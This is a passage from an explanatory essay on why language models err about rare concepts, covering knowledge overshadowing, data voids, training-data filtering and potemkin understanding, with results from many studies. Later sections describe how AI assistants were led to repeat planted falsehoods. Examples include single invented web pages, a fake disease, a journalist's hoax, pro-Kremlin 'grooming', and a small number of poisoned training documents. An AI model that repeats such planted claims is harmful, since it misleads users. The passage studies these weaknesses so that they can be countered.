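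The five hundred hypothetical pages that listed "collusion, sabotage and quorum drift" without explaining them could leave a model in much the same position as Claude when asked about Karpathy. If the model had never seen "quorum drift", it might decline to answer, as it was trained to. The lists could make the term familiar enough to suppress that refusal without teaching the model what it means, in which case more mentions would have made its answer worse.

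These experiments all used the names of people, places and works, so applying their results to concepts is an extrapolation. Concepts might differ because their names often consist of ordinary words, which a model might treat as familiar even if they never appeared together in its training data. That doesn't always happen with titles, since Gemma's "unknown" direction also responded to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. A direct test would independently vary the number of pages that mention a term and the number that explain it, then measure how often the model abstains.

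## How common concepts displace rare ones

A model that can't produce the right answer may give one that is true of something better known, rather than invent one. When asked who wrote a particular paper on scaling laws, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a more famous paper on the subject. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of several examples from large models.

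In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in thousands of wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players. They measured how popular a person or place was by counting the languages in which it has a Wikipedia page. Depending on the subject, about 40 to 70 percent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. The pattern was clearest for the birthplaces of basketball players, where the median wrong answer had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages and the median right answer in 75. The pattern was reversed for film directors, where the median wrong answer had pages in 5 languages and the median right answer in 21. Popularity alone therefore can't explain which wrong answer a model gives.

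### Knowledge overshadowing

Knowledge overshadowing occurs when two facts share most of their wording and a model answers a question about the rarer fact with the answer to the more common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). When they asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The words "AI scientists" determined the answer, and "female" made little difference. This can happen even if all the training text is true. Unlike the singleton bound, which concerns facts missing from the training data, overshadowing can also affect facts the model has seen many times.

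The 2025 paper proposes a law for how often this happens. It uses a relative hallucination rate, R, which is the probability of giving the common answer to the rare question divided by the probability of giving it to the common question, where it is correct. If a model gives the common answer to 90 percent of the common questions and 45 percent of the rare ones, R is 0.5. The law has three parts, each of which holds the other two variables constant:

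R = α log(P/P₀)

R = β log(L/L₀)

R = γ log(S/S₀)

P is how many times more often the common fact appears in the training data. L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that identifies the rare fact. S is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

In one of their examples, a model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. Only the word "singer" rules him out. It is one of the prompt's seven tokens, so L = 7/1 = 7. A longer description of the singer would lower L and make the mistake less likely.

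The 2024 experiments trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on invented events and their locations. The hallucination rate rose with P, the ratio of the common kind of fact to the rare kind. It was 51.2 percent when P was 10, 59.4 percent at 25, 67.8 percent at 50, and 74.4 percent at 100. The increase is roughly linear in the logarithm of P, since a straight line between the rates at 10 and 100 gives 60.4 percent at 25 and 67.4 percent at 50.

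The same line would reach 100 percent, the highest possible rate, at a ratio of about 1,300 to 1, so the law can hold only over a limited range. Within the range they tested, Zhang and colleagues used constants from models trained on random strings of tokens to predict the hallucination rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8 percent of the actual rate.

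The claim about model size is less certain. In the 2024 tests on random strings, the average rate for the Pythia models stayed between 77 and 79 percent from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and rose to 82 percent at 2.8 billion. Neither study's experiments on size included a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on rare facts in most tests of recall.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, CoDA, that needs no further training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time to find those that the model is neglecting, then favours answers that become more probable when the neglected word is present. CoDA raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6 to 49.5 percent on the team's own test set. It can help only if the model already has some knowledge of the rare fact.

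### Changing only the frequency

Studies of natural text can't establish that frequency causes these mistakes. Writers mention a famous musician more often than an obscure one, but they also describe him in more wordings and connect him to more people and events. Any of these differences could affect the model's answer.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, removed them by inventing 50 pairs of people. The researchers wrote 40 training sentences about each person, using the same templates for everyone. Some sentences connected the person to one of two institutions, B and F. At the lowest setting, each person appeared twice with each institution. At the highest, one person in the pair appeared 28 times with B and twice with F, and the other appeared 28 times with F and twice with B. The remaining sentences were about a neutral fact.

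The team further trained three existing models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on these 4,000 sentences. They updated only the last four blocks of layers and started again from the original model for each setting.

The test prompt contained biographies of both people and a question that fitted only one of them. Two facts in the biographies settled the answer. Both biographies also mentioned the same institution, either B or F, so switching it should not change the answer of a model that used only the information in the prompt.

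The institution mentioned in the prompt affected how strongly the models preferred the wrong name to the right one. The researchers measured this preference using the average log-probability per token, then compared prompts that mentioned the wrong person's usual institution with prompts that mentioned the right person's. The table shows how far the preference moved towards the wrong person, averaged over three training runs.

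| Model | 2 mentions of the usual institution | 15 mentions | 28 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

When exposure was equal, there was almost no shift. At 28 mentions, changing the institution multiplied the odds of the wrong name by about 1.76 (e^0.564) per token in Ministral, but by only 1.07 in Llama. The fitted trend rose in all nine runs.

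Because the people, the prompts and the number of sentences stayed the same, the change in relative frequency must have caused the shift. Missing knowledge can't explain it, since the prompt contained everything the model needed. The reported figures are changes in preference, so they don't show how often such a shift leads to a wrong answer. The experiment also used brief extra training on small models, so the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining could be quite different.

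### Frequent cues and frequent tasks

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) had already given a formal account of such shortcuts in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their theory, a model picks out a cue in the prompt, called a key, and then retrieves what to do with it, called a task. The key's frequency is how often the cue appears in the training data. The task's frequency is how often the task goes with the cue in those appearances. Multiplying the two gives the weight of the whole path from cue to answer.

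In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. "50 metres" is associated with advice to walk, while "car wash" is associated with the need to bring a car.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that short distances appear in 10,000 passages, 80 percent of which are about whether to walk, and that car washes appear in 500 passages, 40 percent of which mention bringing the car. The weights are then 8,000 and 200, so the shortcut is 40 times as strong. Under the theorem's assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly 40 to 1.

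The main assumption is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two paths. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a model that understood the request would use the rest of the prompt to favor the right path. An extension of the theorem allows the rest of the prompt a limited influence. If that influence made the right path ten times more likely relative to the shortcut, the shortcut in this example would still be four times as strong as the right path.

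To test the theory, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists except for one fact that rules out one of them. Eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2 percent of cases when the prompt identified the scientists only by name, and in 0 to 3.4 percent when it also included both scientists' profiles.

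Models made many of the errors despite knowing the facts that should have decided the answer. With little thinking, GPT-5.2 correctly answered separate questions about those facts in 86 percent of cases, yet it still chose the wrong scientist in 8 percent of those cases. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame doesn't explain the errors either. The researchers conclude that the link between a person and a particular award or institution matters more than the person's fame. They couldn't count these links in the companies' training data, so this part of the theory remains untested in the large models.

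Tong and colleagues found more direct evidence in 91 questions for which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had named the wrong scientist. When they neutralised the phrase that most favoured the wrong scientist, the model named the right one in 52 percent of attempts, up from 38 percent. Neutralising a phrase that favoured the right scientist lowered this to 15 percent.

### Making the common answer less likely

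If a common answer is too probable, developers could train the model to give it less often. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PretrainRL*. They illustrate the problem with a corpus that mentions red shoes from brand A a thousand times as often as blue shoes from brand B. A model can lower its loss considerably by learning that shoes are red, whatever the brand.

The researchers collected the wrong answers that a model gave most often to each type of question. They then trained it on pairs of right and wrong answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap between the probabilities of the two. DPO alone can do this by making the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely, so they combined it with ordinary next-token training on the right answers. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, the set of questions about mostly obscure subjects.

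| Model | Before | DPO only | Next-token training only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Training on the right answers alone produced about two thirds of the Qwen models' improvement, and making the wrong answers less likely added 8 to 10 points. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 19.4 to 63.4 percent.

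These figures show that a model can learn particular rare facts this way, but not that it becomes less prone to overshadowing on facts outside the training set. The training data was PopQA itself, repeated three times, and the paper's main text describes no separate set of test questions. Training also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 71.8 to 66.1 percent, though its score on one of two mathematics tests rose.

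For quorum drift, someone would have to supply the correct definition as well as the wrong ones. If the model had never learned the correct definition, it could still give other wrong ones after training made "too few members at a meeting" less likely.

### Common words with rare meanings

Technical terms often reuse ordinary words. Suppose a million pages use "quorum" in its usual sense, while only the twenty-one define quorum drift. The ratio is about 48,000 to 1, far above any in the overshadowing experiments. "Drift" in machine learning also usually refers to data changing over time. A model might therefore explain quorum drift as a change in meeting attendance or in the data that the reviewers see. "Gradient hacking" could be misread in a similar way, because in AI safety it means that a model influences its own training, but the usual sense of "hacking" suggests an outside attacker.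 These possible errors are illustrations and have not been measured.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, come closest to measuring this kind of confusion. They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, which included common words with new senses, invented words, and words with their usual senses. They then asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions.

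| Kind of word | Errors, GPT-6-astra | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word in a new sense | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word in its usual sense | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Models made more errors on familiar words given new meanings than on invented words. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, because no model had seen the invented words before. The new meanings were also absent from the training data, so the experiment shows how models handle a special sense they don't know, but not one they have seen a few times.

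DeepSeek answered each question ten more times, and a majority vote did not correct 65 percent of its original errors on the redefined words. Its stated confidence distinguished these errors from correct answers no better than chance.

Studies of real word senses support the same conclusion. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) reports that models still struggle with the less frequent meanings of words, especially in specialist texts. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models favor the dominant senses of "may" and "must", but do substantially better when they see more of the conversation.

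### Whether a definition in the prompt is enough

Stating the rare meaning in the prompt used to work poorly as a remedy. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task that redefined familiar words and symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones because they kept to the usual meaning. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues found a similar decline with redefined physical constants and units.

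The strongest recent models mostly avoid this problem. On 1,244 questions that Wu and Xiao used from the 2023 task, GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0 percent of the time.

Definitions also helped with the invented vocabularies, raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70 to 97 percent. But when the model first wrote its own explanation of each term, accuracy reached only 71 percent, because these explanations corrected 86 answers and made 79 others wrong.

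Real documents are harder. On questions about commercial contracts, supplying the definition raised accuracy only from 79 to 84 percent, and about half of the original errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and some of the model-written questions were probably faulty.

When a definition contradicts a familiar name, small models can fail to follow it in nearly all cases. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort political texts into categories, but swapped the definitions so that a label such as "rally" might have another category's definition. Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions in only 3 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on the original categories made the models use the old meanings even more often. The test is harsher than most real uses of a rare term,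 because every label contradicts its definition.

A user who includes harrowgate's definition in a question to a leading model can expect the model to use the right sense. But the user has to know that the definition is needed, and a fluent answer based on the wrong sense gives little sign that it is. Automatic search may not supply the definition either. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

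## What happens when the few available sources are wrong

Giving a leading model the definition of a rare term usually corrects its answer, but only if the definition is right. When a concept has a single original source, almost everything a model can learn about it in training or through search depends on that source and the pages that copied it.

### Useless text in training

Text can do harm in training without being false. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on two groups of invented biographies. The "useful" group made up an eighth of the training text, and each person in it appeared 100 times. The "junk" group made up the rest and covered 100 million other people, so many that most appeared once or not at all. The researchers then measured how much the models had stored about the useful group.

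The table shows the results, with approximate figures based on the reductions that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
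| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |
| Seven eighths repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

Junk data cut the amount of knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20, even though the model saw each useful biography just as often as before. Showing it the useful biographies ten times as often did not quite make up for the loss. However, repeating facts about the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm.

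Marking the useful text recovered much of the loss. The researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography and gave the model no other sign of which text was worth learning. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that developers could add the domain name to every page in a corpus. The model would then learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

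The junk biographies were junk only because hardly anything in them came up again, not because they were false or badly written. They had the same format as the useful ones. By that standard, much of the long tail is junk, including harrowgate's forum post. The experiment suggests that rare facts make somewhat less rare ones harder to learn, and that adding obscure pages to a corpus could make each obscure fact harder to learn.

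Domain names might not help much with quorum drift either. In the experiment, the marker appeared on an eighth of the training text, so the model had many chances to learn what it signalled. A small forum's name would appear far less often. If other sites rarely repeat what the forum's members write, the model might even learn not to store the forum's text.

### Conflicting and false accounts

Suppose fourteen pages define quorum drift correctly, while seven define it as too few systems taking part in a review. A model that minimised its loss perfectly would give the correct definition a probability of two thirds. If the assistant always gives the most probable answer, it will give the correct definition every time, and a user will never learn that a third of the sources disagree. If the numbers were reversed, it would give the wrong definition every time.

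The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used can reveal such a conflict. If the model gives one answer with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, two answers will disagree in 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44 percent, of cases. The check is useless if all twenty-one pages copied the same mistake, because the model would repeat it in every answer.

A model could do better than counting pages if it learned which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning models on text that included definitions tagged with random strings. One tag marked definitions that helped the model answer other questions in the training data, and another marked definitions that did not. In later training, the model made more use of new definitions with the helpful tag. This kind of learning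 might protect a model from an error on a site that is often wrong about other things, but not from one on a site that is usually right.

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that a roughly constant number of bad documents can be enough to corrupt a model's behaviour, whatever the model's size. The proportion of bad text in a corpus can therefore be a poor guide to the danger.

### What filters remove

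Developers try to remove bad pages before training, but any filter will also discard some good ones, which does more harm to concepts with few correct explanations. If a filter wrongly discarded 20 percent of good pages at random, a concept with ten correct explanations would lose all of them about once in ten million cases, while a concept with only one would lose it in one case out of five.

Real filters make systematic mistakes. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. One rule removed every document with fewer than 50 words, so a page containing only the definition of quorum drift would be removed however accurate it was. Others removed pages with unusual proportions of digits, capital letters or punctuation, which could affect a correct explanation full of formulas or abbreviations.

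The team first blocked websites known for Russian state propaganda. They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 clusters by topic and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

This kind of filter removes pages based on their subject rather than their accuracy, so it must also have removed accurate Russian pages on those subjects, probably including some that rebutted the propaganda. This matters little for a famous war, because the corpus has accounts in 33 other languages, but an episode of local history that only a few Russian pages describe could disappear from the corpus. The filter may still be worth using if most of the removed text was false, but average scores on general benchmarks would barely reflect the loss of a few rare facts.

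### Machine-written copies

Language models can now turn one forum post into hundreds of glossary entries and newsletters. New wordings can help a model learn. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored slightly more when the wording of each person's biography kept changing than when it stayed fixed.

But when Allen-Zhu and Li had the open model LLaMA 2 write 40 versions of each biography, it also added many irrelevant details, usually different ones in each version. Models trained on these versions stored slightly less about the people, which the researchers attribute to the extra details taking up capacity.

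Irrelevant details about an invented person are harmless, but an invented detail about a real concept may be false, and there is little to check it against when only one original source exists. For example, if the first machine-written glossary adds that quorum drift affects only systems from the same developer, later glossaries may copy that too.

Repeatedly training models on text from earlier models can also eliminate rare material. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text from the one before. The models first lost the rare parts of the original data, and their output later became narrow and repetitive, a process the researchers call model collapse.

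A simplified calculation shows why rare material disappears first. Suppose each new corpus is as large as the last, and each of its documents restates the content of a randomly chosen document from the previous one. A fact found in only one document has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next corpus, because about 1/e of the documents are never chosen. If it survives, it can still be lost in any later generation, and it can't return once lost, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 84 percent after ten generations. For a fact that started in twenty-one documents, that chance is only about 3 percent, and a fact that started in a thousand is practically certain to survive.

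Critics object to the assumption that each corpus replaces the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added the machine-written text to the original data instead, as happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay online. Their models did not collapse. They also analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which the extra error from training on generated data grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, the error grows only as the sum

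1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow.

The critics' result makes it unlikely that machine-written text will erase quorum drift while harrowgate's post stays in the corpus. But the post's share of the corpus can still shrink. If machine-written pages about other subjects made the corpus ten times larger, a single training pass would have ten times as much text between appearances of the term. The model would then be less likely to learn the fact, even though the corpus still contained it.

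### Search as a remedy

Search seems to avoid these problems, because a model that can read a page doesn't have to remember it. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with questions from Natural Questions. They first gave the models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. The usual pattern also reversed, and the models did better on questions with fewer relevant documents in the pretraining corpus, as people do when they have the text in front of them.

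Because nobody supplies the right passage in real use, the team added BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. With the top three Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the models did better at every level of coverage and no longer did especially badly on rare facts. The search still found the answer slightly less often for facts with fewer relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues also found that retrieval helped most with the less popular subjects in PopQA.

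These experiments used searches of an encyclopaedia. Volunteers have already removed many of its errors, and it usually has a page for anything a quiz might ask about, but it has none for quorum drift. The term is also hard to find with a keyword search because "quorum" and "drift" both appear on many pages about other things, whereas an invented name such as Arqous would lead straight to the right text.

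Current assistants search the whole web, run several queries and read what they find, but they still miss useful pages. In a preliminary test for *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* by Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT answered 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. For each question, the benchmark lists pages that contain the necessary information. ChatGPT retrieved at least one usable page from the list for 159 questions, or 56 percent. BrowseComp questions combine several obscure clues, so a page should be easier to find when the user already knows the name of the concept. However, an assistant that finds the page can still give a wrong answer if the page is wrong.

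### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a "data void" as a search term for which the available information is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of weather, property and directory pages that software generates for every US town. Someone with a little skill could have gotten their own page into the top results. Quorum drift is in a similar position because the pages about it are a single post and twenty copied pages.

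Most data voids do no harm because nobody searches for them. They become dangerous when many people suddenly do. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, searches for the town's name jumped from almost nothing. Within hours, people had used Twitter and Reddit to associate the town and the gunman with Antifa, a left-wing movement that had nothing to do with the attack. Newsweek reported on the rumour, but search pages cut its headline short, so it appeared to confirm the story. Golebiewski and boyd warn that even headlines meant to deny a rumour can help spread it.

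Assistants that search the web still depend on the few sources available, and they hide some of the signs that those sources may be unreliable. A reader looking at a page of search results can see that everything comes from unfamiliar blogs and forums. An assistant summarizes the same pages in a few fluent paragraphs, and a couple of citations can make the answer look well supported.

### An invented disease

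In 2024 and 2025, several chatbots could tell users about bixonimania, a fictitious eye condition supposedly caused by too much screen time. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented it to show her students how information gets into language models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes mentioning it in a few blog posts and then in preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed.

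She made the hoax easy to detect. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. She thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements and stated in the methods section that the whole paper was made up.

When a user described red eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. This is to be expected, because common concepts displace rare ones. Here, that kept chatbots from suggesting the false disease until the details of the question excluded the well-known conditions.

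Then other researchers cited the preprint, and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the citations indicate that these researchers had not read the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal article made the models treat the disease as even more credible. The article also left out the jokes and the admission of fraud that showed the preprint was false, just as the twenty pages on quorum drift left out harrowgate's example.

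Osmanovic Thunström blames the training data, but the chatbots could also have found her pages by searching, and her account doesn't establish which happened. A test by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain in early 2026 points more clearly to search. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he posted an article on his own little-visited website, ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated his claim that he excelled at it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed practically no earlier searches for the topic, so he had no competition.

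### One invented page per topic

Anecdotes don't show how often this works, because hoaxes that chatbots ignore go unreported. To test it systematically, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. One claim concerned "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a made-up term for places without sensors, tracking or automated decisions. The team published one web page about each claim, on websites that differed in how visible they were to search engines. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a sceptical question about every claim, collecting 504 answers in total.

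The invented page appeared in 31 percent of the answers. The rate was 42.3 percent when the page was on a site with medium or high visibility, and zero when the site had low visibility. The choice of assistant made no significant difference overall. Answers to questions that assumed a conspiracy were the least likely to include the invented page, perhaps because such questions trigger safeguards.

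An answer counted if it used the page's content, cited the page or just listed it as a source, so an answer that warned against the page would also count. The researchers therefore looked for any expression of doubt in the 149 answers that used or cited a page. The table combines the results for the three assistants.

| Tone of the question | Answers in which the page appeared | Answers with a warning, of those that used or cited the page |
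|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

Sceptical questions did little to keep the pages' invented material out of the answers, but they made warnings more common. Across all tones of question, 109 answers repeated the material without any warning, which is 22 percent of all answers and 30 percent of those about the more visible pages.

These rates apply to users who ask about the invented claim by name. Someone who asked about office privacy in general would probably never come across "algorithmic sanctuary zones". The team published only one page per claim, so the rates could be higher with several pages that seem to confirm one another. Success also varied widely from claim to claim, for reasons that the six factors in the analysis did not capture.

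The fifteen false pages failed because the assistants did not retrieve them, so the result for low visibility matters for true pages too. If harrowgate's forum is equally obscure, an assistant might never find the one page with an example, and could answer from a more visible newsletter with the wrong definition.

### Propaganda and missing coverage

The best-known dispute about bad sources concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33 percent of their answers in a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They argued that the network was flooding the web to influence chatbots, a tactic now known as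 "grooming".

According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 percent of answers and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2 percent.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the grooming account against a simpler explanation, data voids. If flooding the web had worked, Pravda's pages should appear in answers to many kinds of question, but if data voids were the cause, they should appear only where reputable sources had written nothing. The researchers took five questions from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five about details that appeared only in Pravda's own stories. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

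Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) referred to a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 were answers to questions about Pravda's own stories. No answer about the three widely debunked claims referred to a Pravda site. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the references better than grooming does.

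They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism is hard to assess, because The Decoder's breakdown counts debunked claims separately.

The audit is good evidence about when chatbots cite Pravda, but weaker evidence about why they repeat false claims. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim, so the other 17 must have drawn on something else, such as other websites or the training data. Two thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The audit also used only thirteen questions, so a few unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

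The two explanations are also partly compatible. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers, which would produce the pattern found in the audit. By June 2025, Sadeghi herself was describing the problem in *AI and Data Voids* as propaganda that exploits gaps in online information. The audit is evidence against the stronger claim that propaganda can displace good reporting on well-covered subjects through volume alone.

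Later results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used a much larger automated audit and found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. The chatbots repeated it least on general questions about Ukraine, and when they presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

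"Contested or false" is a broader category than "false", which explains some of the gap. But the studies are also consistent with each other if good coverage of a topic makes chatbots less likely to repeat false claims about it. Thousands of reporters have written about the war in Ukraine, so chatbots can draw on many true stories about it as well as a false one, whereas in a data void they have only the false one.

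### Removing bad pages or adding good ones

The Global Disinformation Index suggests keeping a regularly updated list of hostile state sites for chatbots to exclude. Such a list could work against a known network, but it would not have caught a Swedish researcher's preprints or a reporter's personal website. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages can't close a data void, because new bad pages can easily replace them while the subject lacks good material.

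Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines attach a warning to searches that lead into a data void, and pass the warning on to chatbots that use those search engines. The warning would help with quorum drift even if every page about it were correct, because users would learn that the answer rests on very few sources. They also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill the voids in advance.

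Researchers who understand a technical concept would have to fill the gaps in its public explanations. If they published a careful explanation of quorum drift on a well-known site, assistants would have a better source to find right away, and later models could learn from it in training. Readers would also have a second account to check the first one against, which twenty copies of the same sentence can't provide.

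## Reciting a definition and using a concept

Most research on coverage tests single facts, such as the name of Love and Money's bassist. A model that answers correctly knows the fact, but it may be able to define a concept such as quorum drift and still fail to recognise a case of it.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this gap with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether an example was a true instance, write an instance that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it did or didn't qualify.

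GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The table shows how often models made mistakes with concepts they had defined correctly.

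| Model | Judging | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 55 percent for judging because they double the rates in that column, so that 100 percent corresponds to random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The table shows the rate before doubling.

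Their theory explains why exams that work for people may not work for models. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question reveals the mistake. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, and f* the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f in F,

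f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly in full only by understanding the concept. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, in which case it can answer all of those questions correctly and still be wrong on others.

The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and notes that the study has no human baseline. The post also halves the figures in all three columns, but the researchers' caption mentions doubling only for judging, so the post's 20 percent for writing and editing is probably too low. Mancoridis and colleagues tried stricter keystones, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, but models that passed these did only modestly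 better on further questions.

Without a human baseline, it is hard to say whether the gap is unique to models. Some tasks may also be unfair to them, since rhymes and syllables depend on sound and models process tokens. But even if people have the same gap, a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use the concept.

The researchers also asked models to judge examples they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before it answers, did so in only 2 percent. Yet R1 was no better than the similar DeepSeek-V3 at writing examples and was worse at editing them, so a model can apply a concept consistently but wrongly.

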